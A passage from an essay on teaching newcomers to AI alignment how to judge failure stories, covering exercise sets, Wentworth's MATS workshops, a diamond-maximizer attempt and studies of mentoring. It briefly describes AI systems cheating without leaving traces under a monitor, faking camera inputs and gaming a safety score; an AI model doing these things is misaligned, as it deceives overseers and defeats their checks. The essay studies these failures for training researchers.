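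A few exercises have answers that anyone can check. In one, two men own three gloves each, any two gloves make a pair, and a pair sells for $5. The learner has to find the ways to split the money that leave neither man better off selling alone. Alone, each can sell one pair for $5. Together they can sell three pairs for $15, so any split works that gives each of them at least $5. In another exercise, scientists keep insects in separate groups and breed from the smallest groups, to see whether the insects will evolve to restrain their breeding. The learner predicts the result and then looks it up. The insects evolved to eat each other's eggs and larvae. Someone who predicted restraint finds out at once that they were wrong, which seldom happens to people who judge failure stories.

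Other exercises are closer to failure stories. Ngo asks how a model that learns by copying a person might go wrong if the person knows more than the model. A learner might imagine a technician who writes reports while looking at a pressure gauge that the model can't see. The model would learn to state pressures confidently with nothing to base them on. This is a good answer because it identifies which part of the training causes the failure. However, the exercise doesn't require the learner to judge how much the failure matters.

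Ngo also asks about penalising a network whenever its internal activity shows unwanted reasoning. The same reasoning might then spread across the network in a form that nobody can detect, much as the coding assistant in the clean-record story learns to cheat without writing about it. The learner has to design an experiment to test whether the reasoning spreads this way, and therefore has to decide what result would count against the story.

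One two-star exercise caused an argument in the comments. Ngo asked readers to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) doesn't solve the alignment problem, and he linked to an answer. In CIRL, an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being told what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. Supporters hope that its uncertainty about those preferences will lead it to accept correction.

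One commenter couldn't see how the linked answer's several assumptions about agents and their goals led to a reason why an AI trained with CIRL would kill anyone. This commenter argued instead that such an AI can learn only what its human teacher can demonstrate or explain, so developers who want a superhuman system will train it some other way. Another commenter thought that most of the reasons people give for doubting CIRL are bad, including every reason given so far on that page. This second commenter considered CIRL promising for some ways of building advanced AI, though not for scaling up today's neural networks, but declined to defend the view there because earlier attempts had changed nobody's mind.

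The best-known objection is no easier to learn from. Arguing against the Berkeley group that favours this approach, MIRI claimed that an AI has no reason to defer to people once it has learned all it can from them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the argument with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about human preferences, but only about the colour. The blogger reports struggling for a very long time to understand MIRI's version. Paul Christiano's position is somewhere between the two sides. He accepts that uncertainty about preferences doesn't remove the basic difficulty in the long run, and he thinks the difficulty is working out what people want from behaviour that is full of mistakes.

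A learner who gives Christiano's answer, or the first commenter's, could disagree with the linked answer and still have a reasonable case. But a learner who concludes that CIRL is promising fails the exercise, because its wording assumes that CIRL doesn't work. A fairer version would ask under which assumptions CIRL fails. A marker could then give credit for any of these answers that states its assumptions, even without knowing which assumptions are true.

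Ngo's readers raised two other problems with teaching by exercises. One pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and suggested that learners investigate some neurons in a new kind of network. Ngo liked the idea but found it too broad, since learners wouldn't know where to begin or how much progress they were making. Another reader liked the exercises in which learners reframe a problem, and thought that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) might have done net harm because its distinctions made it hard to think about the subject in other terms. Reviewers of ARC's contest had the same worry about newcomers all learning from one text.

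### Arguing with the doom list

Hebbar's first problem comes closest to practising how to judge failure stories. The applicant picks an alignment proposal and a task for the AI, then describes the training in as much concrete detail as possible. Next, the applicant chooses two or three arguments that seem important for this proposal from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. The applicant writes about 250 words on each, explaining what it means for the proposal, whether it is valid and, if so, what would go wrong. The applicant also has to look for ways of setting up the training that would make the argument fail.

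One of Hebbar's sample tasks is guarding a diamond with cameras, motion sensors and weapons. Yudkowsky argues that training a system towards a goal doesn't ensure that it will pursue that goal in new situations. To apply this argument to the guard, an applicant has to name another goal it could learn, such as keeping the alarm silent, and describe a situation in which that goal leads to a different action. For example, a robber might cut the alarm's power, which would leave a guard with that goal nothing more to do. The applicant then has to argue the other side. If the developers include many break-ins with a dead alarm in the training, a guard whose only goal is a silent alarm will score badly. The applicant has to say whether other wrong goals would remain after this training.

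ARC's entrants mostly tried to get around counterexamples, whereas Hebbar's applicants can conclude that the counterexample is wrong. They then suggest a change to the proposal and say whether more changes of the same kind might eventually work or whether there is a fundamental obstacle. In an optional part, they describe the broadest class of proposals that the flaw rules out, which is what Abram Demski wants from a helpful breaker. In another problem, applicants analyse one point of their choice from the published disagreement between Yudkowsky, Christiano and DeepMind's alignment team.

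Hebbar expected good answers to be valuable as research, and MIRI offered prizes, probably of around $5,000 for excellent ones. The set was also an entrance test, so later success by people who did well on it would be weak evidence that the exercises taught them anything. Someone who recommended the set more widely was impressed by how well it got people to think about central problems and notice their own confusions. A member of Hebbar's team, who had helped with the exercises, replied that most people couldn't choose between these exercises and Ngo's without more information about why they were good. That complaint is still fair, because an impression of how people engaged with the exercises doesn't show what they could do afterwards.

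### Filling the universe with diamond

Hebbar's second problem gives the applicant a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and replaces human values with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. The applicant describes, ideally in detailed pseudocode, how to build an AI that would achieve this, since descriptions in words tend to hide the part that is hard to specify. The applicant also lists every difficulty, even if no scheme looks promising.

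The problem is older than Hebbar's set. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page on a website that Yudkowsky used to explain alignment, argues that the problem is still extremely hard even though its goal is simple, so the complexity of human values can't be the only difficulty in alignment.

The following attempt is an invented example, not a real submission to Hebbar. Its early steps follow Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. The chemical counterexamples and the final repair are new.

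**Naive solution.** Start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed. As Yudkowsky (2015) explains, AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as observations come in. It then picks the action with the best expected result. The score of an action *a* is

score(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) × U(*h*, *a*)

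where the sum runs over all hypotheses *h* about the world, P(*h*) is the probability of each, and U(*h*, *a*) is how much diamond the action would lead to if *h* were true. The AI sees through a webcam, so let U be the amount of diamond that the webcam will show.

The AI can get the highest score by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. In Arbital's example, it builds a second machine to take over the webcam. This is the same failure as Christiano's faked camera feed, and unlimited computing power only makes the AI search for it more thoroughly.

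The repair is to count the diamonds in the world and ignore the picture. But AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs, and there is no general way to find the diamonds inside one. The repair therefore allows only hypotheses that simulate a world of atoms, in which each atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. U is then the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four atoms, all of them carbon.

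A breaker might attack this definition first, using neopentane, a gas whose molecules contain five carbon atoms, one of which bonds to the other four. The formula therefore counts a fifth of the carbon in neopentane as diamond. This counterexample is valid but hardly matters, because the AI would score about five times as much by turning the same carbon into diamond.

Lonsdaleite is a more serious problem. Like diamond, it is a form of carbon in which every atom bonds to four others, but its crystal structure is different. The formula gives the two materials the same score, so the AI would make whichever was cheaper. A longer formula that also checks how the atoms are arranged would fix this.

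The next failure arises because real atoms, unlike these simple ones, have parts that obey quantum mechanics. The AI can only consider worlds made of simple atoms, so it has to explain quantum experiments with such a world. According to Arbital, the simplest such explanation is a giant computer, built out of simple atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the result to the webcam. The AI then tries to make diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer. Arbital doesn't predict what the AI would do in the real world as a result.

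Adding quantum hypotheses without changing the formula doesn't help. A quantum world contains none of the simple carbon atoms the formula refers to, so U is zero there whatever the AI does. These hypotheses therefore add nothing to any action's score, and the AI's choice depends only on the worlds made of simple atoms, however improbable they are.

Rewriting the formula in terms of modern physics might not solve the problem either, because people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and there may be something more fundamental beneath them. Arbital also expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers any new physics. A realistic AI would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time, and the old formula would then no longer refer to anything.

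Instead of using the formula, a designer could give the AI ten thousand samples labelled as diamond or not diamond, and have it look in its current model of the world for whatever distinguishes the two groups.

The next failure is that the AI learns the wrong rule. "Diamond" separates the groups of samples, but so does "anything that the laboratory's tester reads as diamond", and an AI that learned this second rule could fill the universe with testers rigged to read "diamond". The programmers could add fakes that fool the tester, but the AI could then learn to predict what a more careful chemist would say. These are the opening rounds of ARC's game about the vault. Also, if no sample contains carbon-14, a heavier kind of carbon that forms the same bonds, the AI can't tell from the samples whether carbon-14 counts. It could ask the programmers, but Arbital points out that it would then need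 a definition of "programmer" that still works when its model of physics changes.

The failure stories in this attempt differ greatly in importance. Neopentane can be ignored and lonsdaleite needs an extra line in the formula, but no formula that assumes a fixed picture of the world can handle the problem with physics. A learner who lists all of them with equal emphasis has shown that they can find failures, but not that they can judge them. Hebbar's instructions reward finding failures, since applicants are supposed to write down everything. A teacher who wanted to train judgement could also have the learner rank the difficulties and defend the ranking.

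One applicant published an expanded answer that takes a different approach. Physicists build the best simulation of the universe they can, the unlimited computer tries every possible AI design in it, and people build the design that produces the most diamond. The applicant gave this at most a 15% chance of working, and worried most that a malevolent agent inside one of the simulations would exploit the search. If the measure of diamond were even slightly wrong, such a large search would also strongly favour designs that exploit the error. Mistaking lonsdaleite, another crystalline form of carbon, for diamond would be a harmless example. The exercise led the applicant to some of the standard worries about alignment, which is presumably its purpose.

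### Six weeks of workshops

Wentworth's course met online four days a week, usually for about an hour. Rohan, a participant, wrote a day-by-day account, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, which includes the instructions for nearly every workshop and a record of which ones Rohan couldn't do.

In the course's first exercise, participants paired up, found a topic in alignment they disagreed about and discussed it for ten minutes, then changed partners and chose a new topic. Rohan found this difficult because they turned out to have few views of their own. The next day's exercise was the Alignment Game Tree, a group form of builder-breaker in which people list as many proposals, objections and repairs as they can in a shared document. This was also difficult for someone who didn't already know the proposals and their weaknesses, so Rohan suggested playing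 it with descriptions of them at hand.

The group returned to the game in the fifth week and also asked which failures kept turning up across different proposals. Wentworth calls these taut constraints and thinks they are the core problems that any solution has to face. This gives newcomers a usable rule for weighting failure stories, since counting how often a failure recurs doesn't require an expert's intuition.

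The count can mislead, though. A vague story in which the designers overlooked something fits every proposal, as Rohin Shah pointed out to Christiano, so it would get the highest count. Before playing, the participants had also looked at Yudkowsky's list and Wentworth's own essays on why various proposals fail. If the same few objections kept coming up, that may partly have been because everyone had just read them. A group would learn more from the overlap if it first did the exercise without the reading and then compared its list with another group's.

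Other workshops dealt with evidence. In "You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring", participants read summaries of experiments, mostly in machine learning, and explained how each might fail to measure what the researchers thought. They did this to practise foreseeing misleading results, whether or not the paper was flawed. The model that got an excellent safety score after mistaking the interruption tile for an object to collect would be a good case for this exercise, because learners could guess the problem before reading the model's reasoning. With a stock of such cases, a teacher could count learners' false alarms as well as their hits.

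Participants also looked for the closest real-world analogy to an alignment strategy. One proposal, debate, has two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Wentworth compared it to a jury trial and took the unreliability of juries as a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear the strongest case for debate before dismissing it. That caution seems right, because an analogy supports a failure story only if both cases share the cause of the failure. Juries may go wrong for reasons unrelated to the format, such as a lack of time or expertise. For some proposals, Rohan found no good analogy and learned little.

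Rohan couldn't do several of the exercises. In one, participants imagined a computer that finishes any program within microseconds and started writing a program for some hard task, such as finding the goals inside a neural network. The purpose was to notice what stood in the way, but Rohan couldn't think how to begin and didn't reach any obstacles. The second week's main experiment was to train a small image classifier and analyse mathematically how its errors respond to changes in its parameters. Rohan and some others didn't get far with this, or with the session two days later on interpreting the results. Rohan also didn't finish the writing due in the third week. Another participant commented that the two of them seemed to have struggled with the same exercises.

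Rohan still thought the course was very good and wanted to repeat several exercises, including one in which participants write down everything they know about alignment. Some of the benefit came from learning what they weren't yet able to do. But this is one volunteer's account, and Rohan warned that other people's experiences differed. Whether an exercise felt useful is also a poor guide to whether it improved someone's judgement of failure stories.

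Wentworth replied that many exercises had needed more time than he gave them, and that which ones suited a person depended on what they already knew. He thought people reading through the list would wrongly skip some that would have helped them, so it was hard to avoid trying them all. He had also recorded linear algebra lectures that covered much of what people found difficult in the experiments, but too late for this group.

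Wentworth thought he had made a fundamental mistake in only one workshop. Participants were supposed to turn an intuitive idea, such as the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, into a mathematical conjecture and then prove it. Many of them stopped at a definition, which left them nothing to prove, because a conjecture needs assumptions and properties that are supposed to follow from them. Wentworth hadn't stressed this point. He had run the workshop before, but with people who were selected differently and needed quite different help. The omission fits what Collins calls mismatched salience. Wentworth could state the missing rule in a sentence once he had watched people fail without it, so anyone who writes exercises has good reason to watch beginners attempt them.

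### One chance to catch a ball

The most concrete of the workshops used a toy car track, a metal ball and a cup. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes it in a story based on several real sessions. The ball rolls down the track and off the edge of a table, and participants have to decide where to put the cup on the floor so that the ball lands in it. They can take any measurements they like, and can even roll the ball down the track if they stop it at the bottom, but they get only one complete run. This limit represents the situation with advanced AI, where developers may not survive a failed first attempt.

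In the story, Alison treats this as a textbook problem. She works out the ball's speed from the height of the ramp, then uses the speed to work out how far away it will land. At the last moment she remembers that some of the energy goes into making the ball spin. If the ball drops 40 centimetres on the ramp and 75 more to the floor, the simplest calculation puts the landing point about 1.10 metres away. Allowing for the spin of a solid ball that rolls without slipping, it is about 0.93 metres, and the difference is wider than most cups. But Alison has also noticed that the ramp bends and ignored it because she decided the effect would be too hard to calculate, and the ball misses.

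Robert, a surgeon who barely remembers any physics, doubts that the textbook problems describe the ramp in front of him, so he films the ball rolling down it. He notices that the ramp bends only after watching the video about ten times. To test whether the bending matters, he starts calculating the ball's speed at various points from the video. He then realises that he doesn't need to understand the ramp, because he can read the ball's speed at the bottom from the video and calculate only the fall, which he has already checked by filming a dropped ball. His ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which Wentworth and Lorell count as a success.

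They conclude that most people put extra effort into what they already know how to do, when they should examine the parts they don't understand. Someone judging failure stories can make Alison's mistake by working out an easy objection in detail and skipping a vague one because it is hard to analyse. The exercise is unusual among these because participants find out within seconds whether they were right.

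In the comments, Wentworth estimated that about 5–15% of people succeeded, and that about half of those successes were luck. One person left out a factor of two in the simplest calculation and happened to get the right answer for that day's ramp. About half of the people who estimated the speed from video succeeded, but he recalled only four such cases. One group that failed had averaged the speeds from the video and the energy calculation, as a compromise between two members. Careful participants should do well, because the ball lands in the same place every time.

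Some people may have failed because the rules were unclear. Several readers had thought of measuring the speed at the bottom but assumed that the rules discouraged it, and Wentworth edited the post to make this clearer. One reader objected that the AI equivalent of this trick would be letting a dangerous system run and cutting the power just before it kills everyone. If people in the workshops misread the rules in the same way, the low success rate partly measures how willing they were to ask for permission.

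The commenter Jim Pivarski was confident that the ball's spin would make very little difference. He later explained that physicists train an intuition for which effects are large enough to matter. That intuition is very close to the skill of weighing failure stories, and here it seems to have misled him, since a solid ball that rolls without slipping has two-sevenths of its kinetic energy in the spin. A few minutes of algebra or a video would settle the matter, but nobody can correct an alignment researcher's sense of proportion so easily.

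The story ends before anyone finds out whether the lesson lasts. When Alison asks for a similar problem to try again, the workshop leader brings up AI. A teacher could easily have given her a second physical puzzle with a different hidden snag. If people who had missed the cup did better on the new puzzle than people who had never tried the first one, that would be some evidence that they had learned a general habit, not just a trick with a camera.

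### Problems and worked problems

Most of Ngo's and Hebbar's exercises give a problem without a solution. A worked problem also includes a step-by-step solution, which the learner studies before trying something similar. The rounds in ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* and Arbital's treatment of the diamond problem are worked problems.

Psychologists have good evidence that beginners learn some subjects faster from worked examples. John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) taught students to rearrange algebraic equations. Some students alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem, while others solved every problem themselves. The students with worked examples spent less time on the lesson, and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. Sweller's explanation is that searching for a solution uses up beginners' attention, leaving little for noticing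 how problems of that kind work. Rohan's attempt at the imaginary computer looks like an extreme case, since it involved a lot of searching without anything to learn from.

In Sweller and Cooper's experiments, worked examples gave an advantage only on problems with the same structure as the examples. This is a serious limitation for failure stories, because the failures that most need catching may have a structure that no example covers. A reader of ARC's worked rounds may become good at inventing a slightly smarter human simulator without getting better at catching those failures.

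Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others found that as learners gain experience, worked examples stop helping and eventually do worse than plain problem-solving, probably because people waste effort on explanations they no longer need. This suggests starting newcomers on worked failure stories, then removing the last step, then the last two, until they are writing the whole story. Wentworth's course gave everyone the same bare prompts, although he thought what people got from each workshop depended on their background.

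An algebra teacher knows the correct steps to show students, but a worked failure story shows only how one researcher reasoned. The researcher can still make it more useful by including the stories that went nowhere. Neopentane is a small example. Published arguments seldom mention objections that the author considered and dropped, so readers see what a serious failure looks like but have no rejected objections to compare it with.

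Newer courses offer more worked material on the technical side. ARENA, which trains people for engineering work in alignment, has learners write code that automatic tests can check, and provides written solutions for anyone who gets stuck. Rohan lacked this kind of support during the experiment week. Passing the tests shows that somebody can build an experiment, but choosing which failure story deserves one is a different skill. Google DeepMind's short course on AGI safety, which its alignment team released in 2025, teaches the arguments themselves through brief talks and exercises. It takes a little over an hour, so it can introduce the main failure stories but leaves little time to practise ranking them.

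### Comparing reasons with a panel

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions, developed a training method called ShadowBox. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options, such as actions to take or things to worry about, and write down their reasons. They then see how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note what the experts noticed that they missed. The experts give their rankings and reasons in advance, so they don't have to be present.

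Klein and his colleagues tried this with American soldiers and Marines, using scenarios about tense encounters with civilians. After training, the trainees' rankings were closer to the panel's. This is more relevant than most of the evidence from security courses, because the trainees practised weighing options instead of listing dangers. But the method directly trains people to match the panel, and the result doesn't show how anyone behaved in a real encounter.

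This exercise would be easy to adapt to alignment. A scenario could present the proposal to train a coding assistant against a monitor, followed by five failure stories, including the escape story and the clean-record story. The learner would rank the stories, give reasons and read the panel's reasons. Halfway through, the scenario could add the training details that give the escape story a mechanism. The learner and the panel would then rank the stories again, to see whether the learner moves the escape story as far as the panel does.

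The experts on an alignment panel would disagree, and averaging their rankings would be the worst solution, for the same reason that averaging the two speeds of the ball was a mistake. If Christiano and DeepMind's researchers both ranked the story about a vastly superhuman planner, a ranking midway between theirs would represent neither view and have no reasoning behind it.

The panel's rankings could instead stay separate, each with its author's reasons. The learner would then see that DeepMind's lower ranking depends on assuming that capabilities won't advance in one large jump. The learner could also read one expert's assumptions and predict how that expert would rank a new set of stories. Even when experts disagree, this exercise has a right answer, which is the ranking that expert gives. A learner who can predict several experts' rankings has understood the disagreement, but still has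 to decide whose assumptions to accept.

Some of the scenarios should have known outcomes. Experimenters have tested a few failure stories on real models, and a panel of experts could rank these stories before seeing the results. Learners could then see which experts judged those cases well, and take that into account when the panel disagrees about something nobody can test. Experts who judge today's models well might not do as well with much more capable ones, so their track record wouldn't settle who is right.

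The written reasons may also be wrong. In the experiment that Polanyi cited, people came to anticipate a shock but couldn't identify the syllables that warned them of it. An expert could likewise rank stories well without knowing why, and then explain the ranking wrongly. A panel can't detect this from its own answers. One check would be to remove from a story the feature that an expert calls decisive, and see whether the expert's ranking changes.

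## Learning from a mentor in the MATS and Refine programmes

A mentor can read one learner's half-finished argument, point to the step that fails and ask why the learner expected it to hold, whereas an expert on a panel writes down reasons once for everybody. Many alignment researchers think newcomers acquire judgement through this kind of mentoring, and several programmes now pair newcomers with experienced people for a few months.

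### Twelve weeks at MATS

The largest programme is MATS, which began in late 2021. Wentworth ran his six-week exercise course there. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, a page for applicants, that summer's cohort was to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, more than any before it. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, on a research project with one or more mentors. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, from the UK's AI Security Institute and from small research groups such as ARC. MATS scheduled another cohort for 28 September to 4 December 2026 and plans to start the next on 19 January 2027.

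About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of admissions records, apparently by MATS (2026). A language model screened and scored the applications, about 600 applicants went on to the mentors, and about 120 received offers. For the winter cohort, MATS may also test the "research taste" of applicants for empirical research, meaning their sense of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

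MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and messages between meetings. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and stalled projects. Abram Demski, who reworked the builder-breaker game, offers each fellow an hour alone and a two-hour group meeting. Another mentor uses the weekly hour to go through the fellow's research log. At ARC, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not uncommon, and a typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

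At the minimum, a fellow spends 12 hours with a mentor in 12 weeks of 40 hours each. Checkhov, the Moscow physicist who showed the Glasgow group how to measure sapphire, needed about 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. If judging failure stories takes as much side-by-side work, 12 weeks are too short for a fellow who gets only the minimum. However, MATS (2026) reported in *Applying to MATS* that about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. In August 2026 MATS also opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months.

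Anthropic runs a similar fellowship of its own, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs one called Astra.

### What an expert keeps track of

In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* (2022), Wentworth argues that a large part of real-world expertise, plausibly most of it, consists of "illegible skills", which are hard to teach by direct explanation and which a teacher may not notice. He thinks many of these skills involve tracking some extra piece of information while doing the task. For example, someone might keep an estimate of a machine's internal state while operating it, or of what another person is thinking and feeling during a conversation. A learner who watches sees only the actions, so the learner should ask what the expert is tracking.

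A novice may read the proposal to train a coding assistant against a monitor as a list of safeguards. An experienced reader might keep asking which behaviour would now earn the highest score. Once the proposal adds a penalty for flagged runs, that behaviour changes from cheating openly to cheating without writing about it, which is most of what happens in the clean-record story. A mentor could explain this habit in a sentence, but they would first have to notice that they have it.

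A comment under *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?* objects that finding out what someone tracks isn't as simple as asking them. In another example there, a commenter tracks a kind of cloud around a knife's blade, covering everywhere it might go, and noticed this mainly when they saw that other people didn't. A mentor may likewise discover what they track by watching a newcomer who doesn't track it. Mentors therefore have good reason to watch fellows judge failure stories, as well as judging stories in front of them.

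In *MATS Models* (2022), Wentworth explained how he organised his own group. He put newcomers in teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who writes up the team's ideas and helps the others say what they mean. He thought that few people have even two of these skills, and that in a group of four somebody is usually just watching. Everyone was supposed to do some of everything, but each person only had to make sure that their own part got done.

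A distillitator helps a theorist put a vague intuition into words without distorting it. They ask for a physical example whenever the theorist says something abstract, repeat back what they have understood, and ask what kind of thing each term refers to. Wentworth thinks almost nobody is persistent enough in asking for examples. In his own example, the theorist starts with a party. Ten people could each do many different things that night, and the host wants one particular combination, so every invitation has to give the same time and place. The pair then work towards a general claim, that a system can steer the world into a narrow set of outcomes only if its actions consistently point the same way, and after that towards a mathematical version.

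Wentworth used this method to help newcomers develop their own ideas, but a newcomer could also use it on a mentor. If the mentor calls a failure story unconvincing, the newcomer could ask for a similar story that would be convincing, guess what makes the difference, and let the mentor correct the guess. This might bring out some of the mentor's relational tacit knowledge.

Wentworth's distillitator must not suggest failure modes, because it is easy to accidentally replace somebody's vague idea with a different one. In the builder-breaker game, however, the breaker attacks as soon as there is a proposal, so someone who has learned only from the game may attack an idea before its owner has stated it clearly.

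In one exercise, Wentworth asked participants to design quick experiments that give a broad view of a system instead of answering one yes-or-no question. For example, they might look at the largest singular values of a matrix inside a neural network, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. These can show whether information passes through a bottleneck, and may also reveal something nobody was looking for. Wentworth reported that the exercise still relied heavily on him to tell each group how well its ideas would give a broad view, and that he needed to make it more legible. He may have been using a skill he couldn't explain, or he may just not have found the explanation yet. He also had no idea whether any of his workshops taught lasting skills.

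### Labels from a mentor

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he says that few people are good at strategic thinking when they start research, and that the best way to learn it is to try things, make predictions, see which were right, and repeat. He thinks a mentor can speed this up considerably by providing "supervised data", the machine learning term for examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat". A mentor can tell a researcher the same afternoon that they have picked a bad project, which may take the researcher months to find out alone.

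In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda writes that choosing problems is the most visible part of research taste. Taste also includes sensing which experiments will be informative, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, judging how plausible a theory is, and identifying the assumptions that matter. The last two are close to judging an AI failure story. Nanda experiences some of his taste as excitement or boredom, which a newcomer can't copy from a description.

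The interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests a way to collect such labels in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). The learner lists research ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from one to ten, and discusses the ratings. A fellow could do the same with failure stories. At five stories a week, they would have 60 ratings after 12 weeks. That is fewer than the thousands of X-rays a radiologist learns from, but more ratings than a reader of published essays gets.

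If a mentor's verdicts work like supervised data, a fellow could learn the mentor's mistakes, as a neural network trained on mislabelled photographs learns the errors in its labels. An interpretability researcher can often run an experiment within weeks and learn whether the mentor was right. But when a failure story is about an AI system that nobody has built, the mentor's verdict may be the only label the fellow gets.

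Mentors may also supply the judgement themselves instead of teaching it. Arthur Conmy tells MATS applicants that he enjoys being closely involved in projects, and finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream set the project's direction and let fellows choose their tactics. This is a sensible way to produce good research in 12 weeks, but the paper partly reflects the mentor's sense of what matters, and a fellow could finish it without much practice at choosing a direction.

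### Who would have succeeded anyway

In August 2026, MATS reported that it had 631 alumni and that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. Earlier that year, it reported 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. The two figures cover different groups, so the decline may only mean that recent graduates haven't found jobs yet.

Alumni may do well because MATS taught them, or because it admitted able people who would have done well anyway. In 2024 MATS published a survey of 72 alumni, who made up 46% of the alumni from its first four cohorts. Of the respondents, 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. One alumnus valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" most. Another described "an osmosis process" that took in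 seminars, parties and conversations with other people's mentors. These accounts fit Collins's idea of collective knowledge, but they would also fit a newcomer merely picking up the opinions of the people around them.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, considers this the most significant figure in the report. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), she argues that anyone keen enough to do the fellowship unpaid would probably have found a way into alignment research anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor.

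Thomas-Walters examined 17 talent programmes, including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and Astra. None had published data comparing participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own guesses. For example, 78% of surveyed MATS alumni said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise.

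She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If the cut-off were 70 points, people who scored 70 and 69 should be about equally able, so any large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up where people work and what they have published. The cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

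The method works best when luck partly determines scores near the cut-off, which seems to be the case. According to MATS, application materials explained 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied in the comments that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster. Another commenter wanted MATS to admit some applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows, and that weaker fellows could waste top mentors' time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. These objections don't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which only requires someone to look up past applicants. A better objection to it came from a commenter involved with another programme, ML4Good, whose organisers expect most of the benefit to come from the best three participants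 in a group of fifteen, and nobody who narrowly missed a place resembles those three.

Career data would also be weak evidence of judgement, because a job offer can follow from a good reference. In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded from the survey that alumni name skill less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the other answers are added together, since skill was the most common single answer.

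### A test that MATS could give twice

MATS already has something closer to a test of judgement. Many mentors in the empirical track asked applicants for summer 2026 to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, and 393 applicants did. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors chose to rank 47% of the applicants in the test's top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the test were worthless. Applicants caught misusing AI tools scored about as well on average as the top tier, so the test measures a person's taste only if they take it unaided.

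MATS could give a new version of this test at the end of the programme, both to fellows and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the fellows improved more than the applicants, that would be much better evidence of teaching than the fellows' careers. The new version could include failure stories that researchers have since tested, so that fellows wouldn't score well just by agreeing with their mentors.

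Mentors' ratings of fellows can't replace such a test. Mentors rate skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four ratings are correlated, so MATS treats them as a single impression of quality. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the ratings with applicants' scores on a coding test. In three cohorts, high scorers were more likely to get in, but mentors did not rate them higher afterwards. This is partly because nearly everyone admitted had done reasonably well on the test. The result still suggests that mentors value something other than coding ability, though we can't tell from the ratings what it is.

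### Students of future prizewinners

Other sciences have trained apprentices for much longer. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported in *Scientific Elite* (1977) that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked under older laureates. Those she interviewed thought these mentors had taught them less about facts than about what good work was and which problems mattered. But famous scientists can choose their students, and ambitious students seek them out, so the mentoring may not explain the prizes.

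Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to account for this selection in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. They used mentorship records for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, together with about 1.17 million papers from 1960 to 2017. They matched students whose mentors won a scientific prize after training them with similar students whose mentors had comparable records and reputations but did not win. Neither group could therefore have chosen a mentor because of a prize.

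The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win a prize, to enter the US National Academy of Sciences or to become stars in their field. They were also more likely to pioneer research topics and to bloom late, in mid-career. Ma and colleagues infer that future prizewinners passed on to their students a hidden ability to produce and communicate celebrated research. This would be tacit knowledge, but the researchers did not observe any mentor teaching it. They inferred it from the difference that remained after matching everything they could measure.

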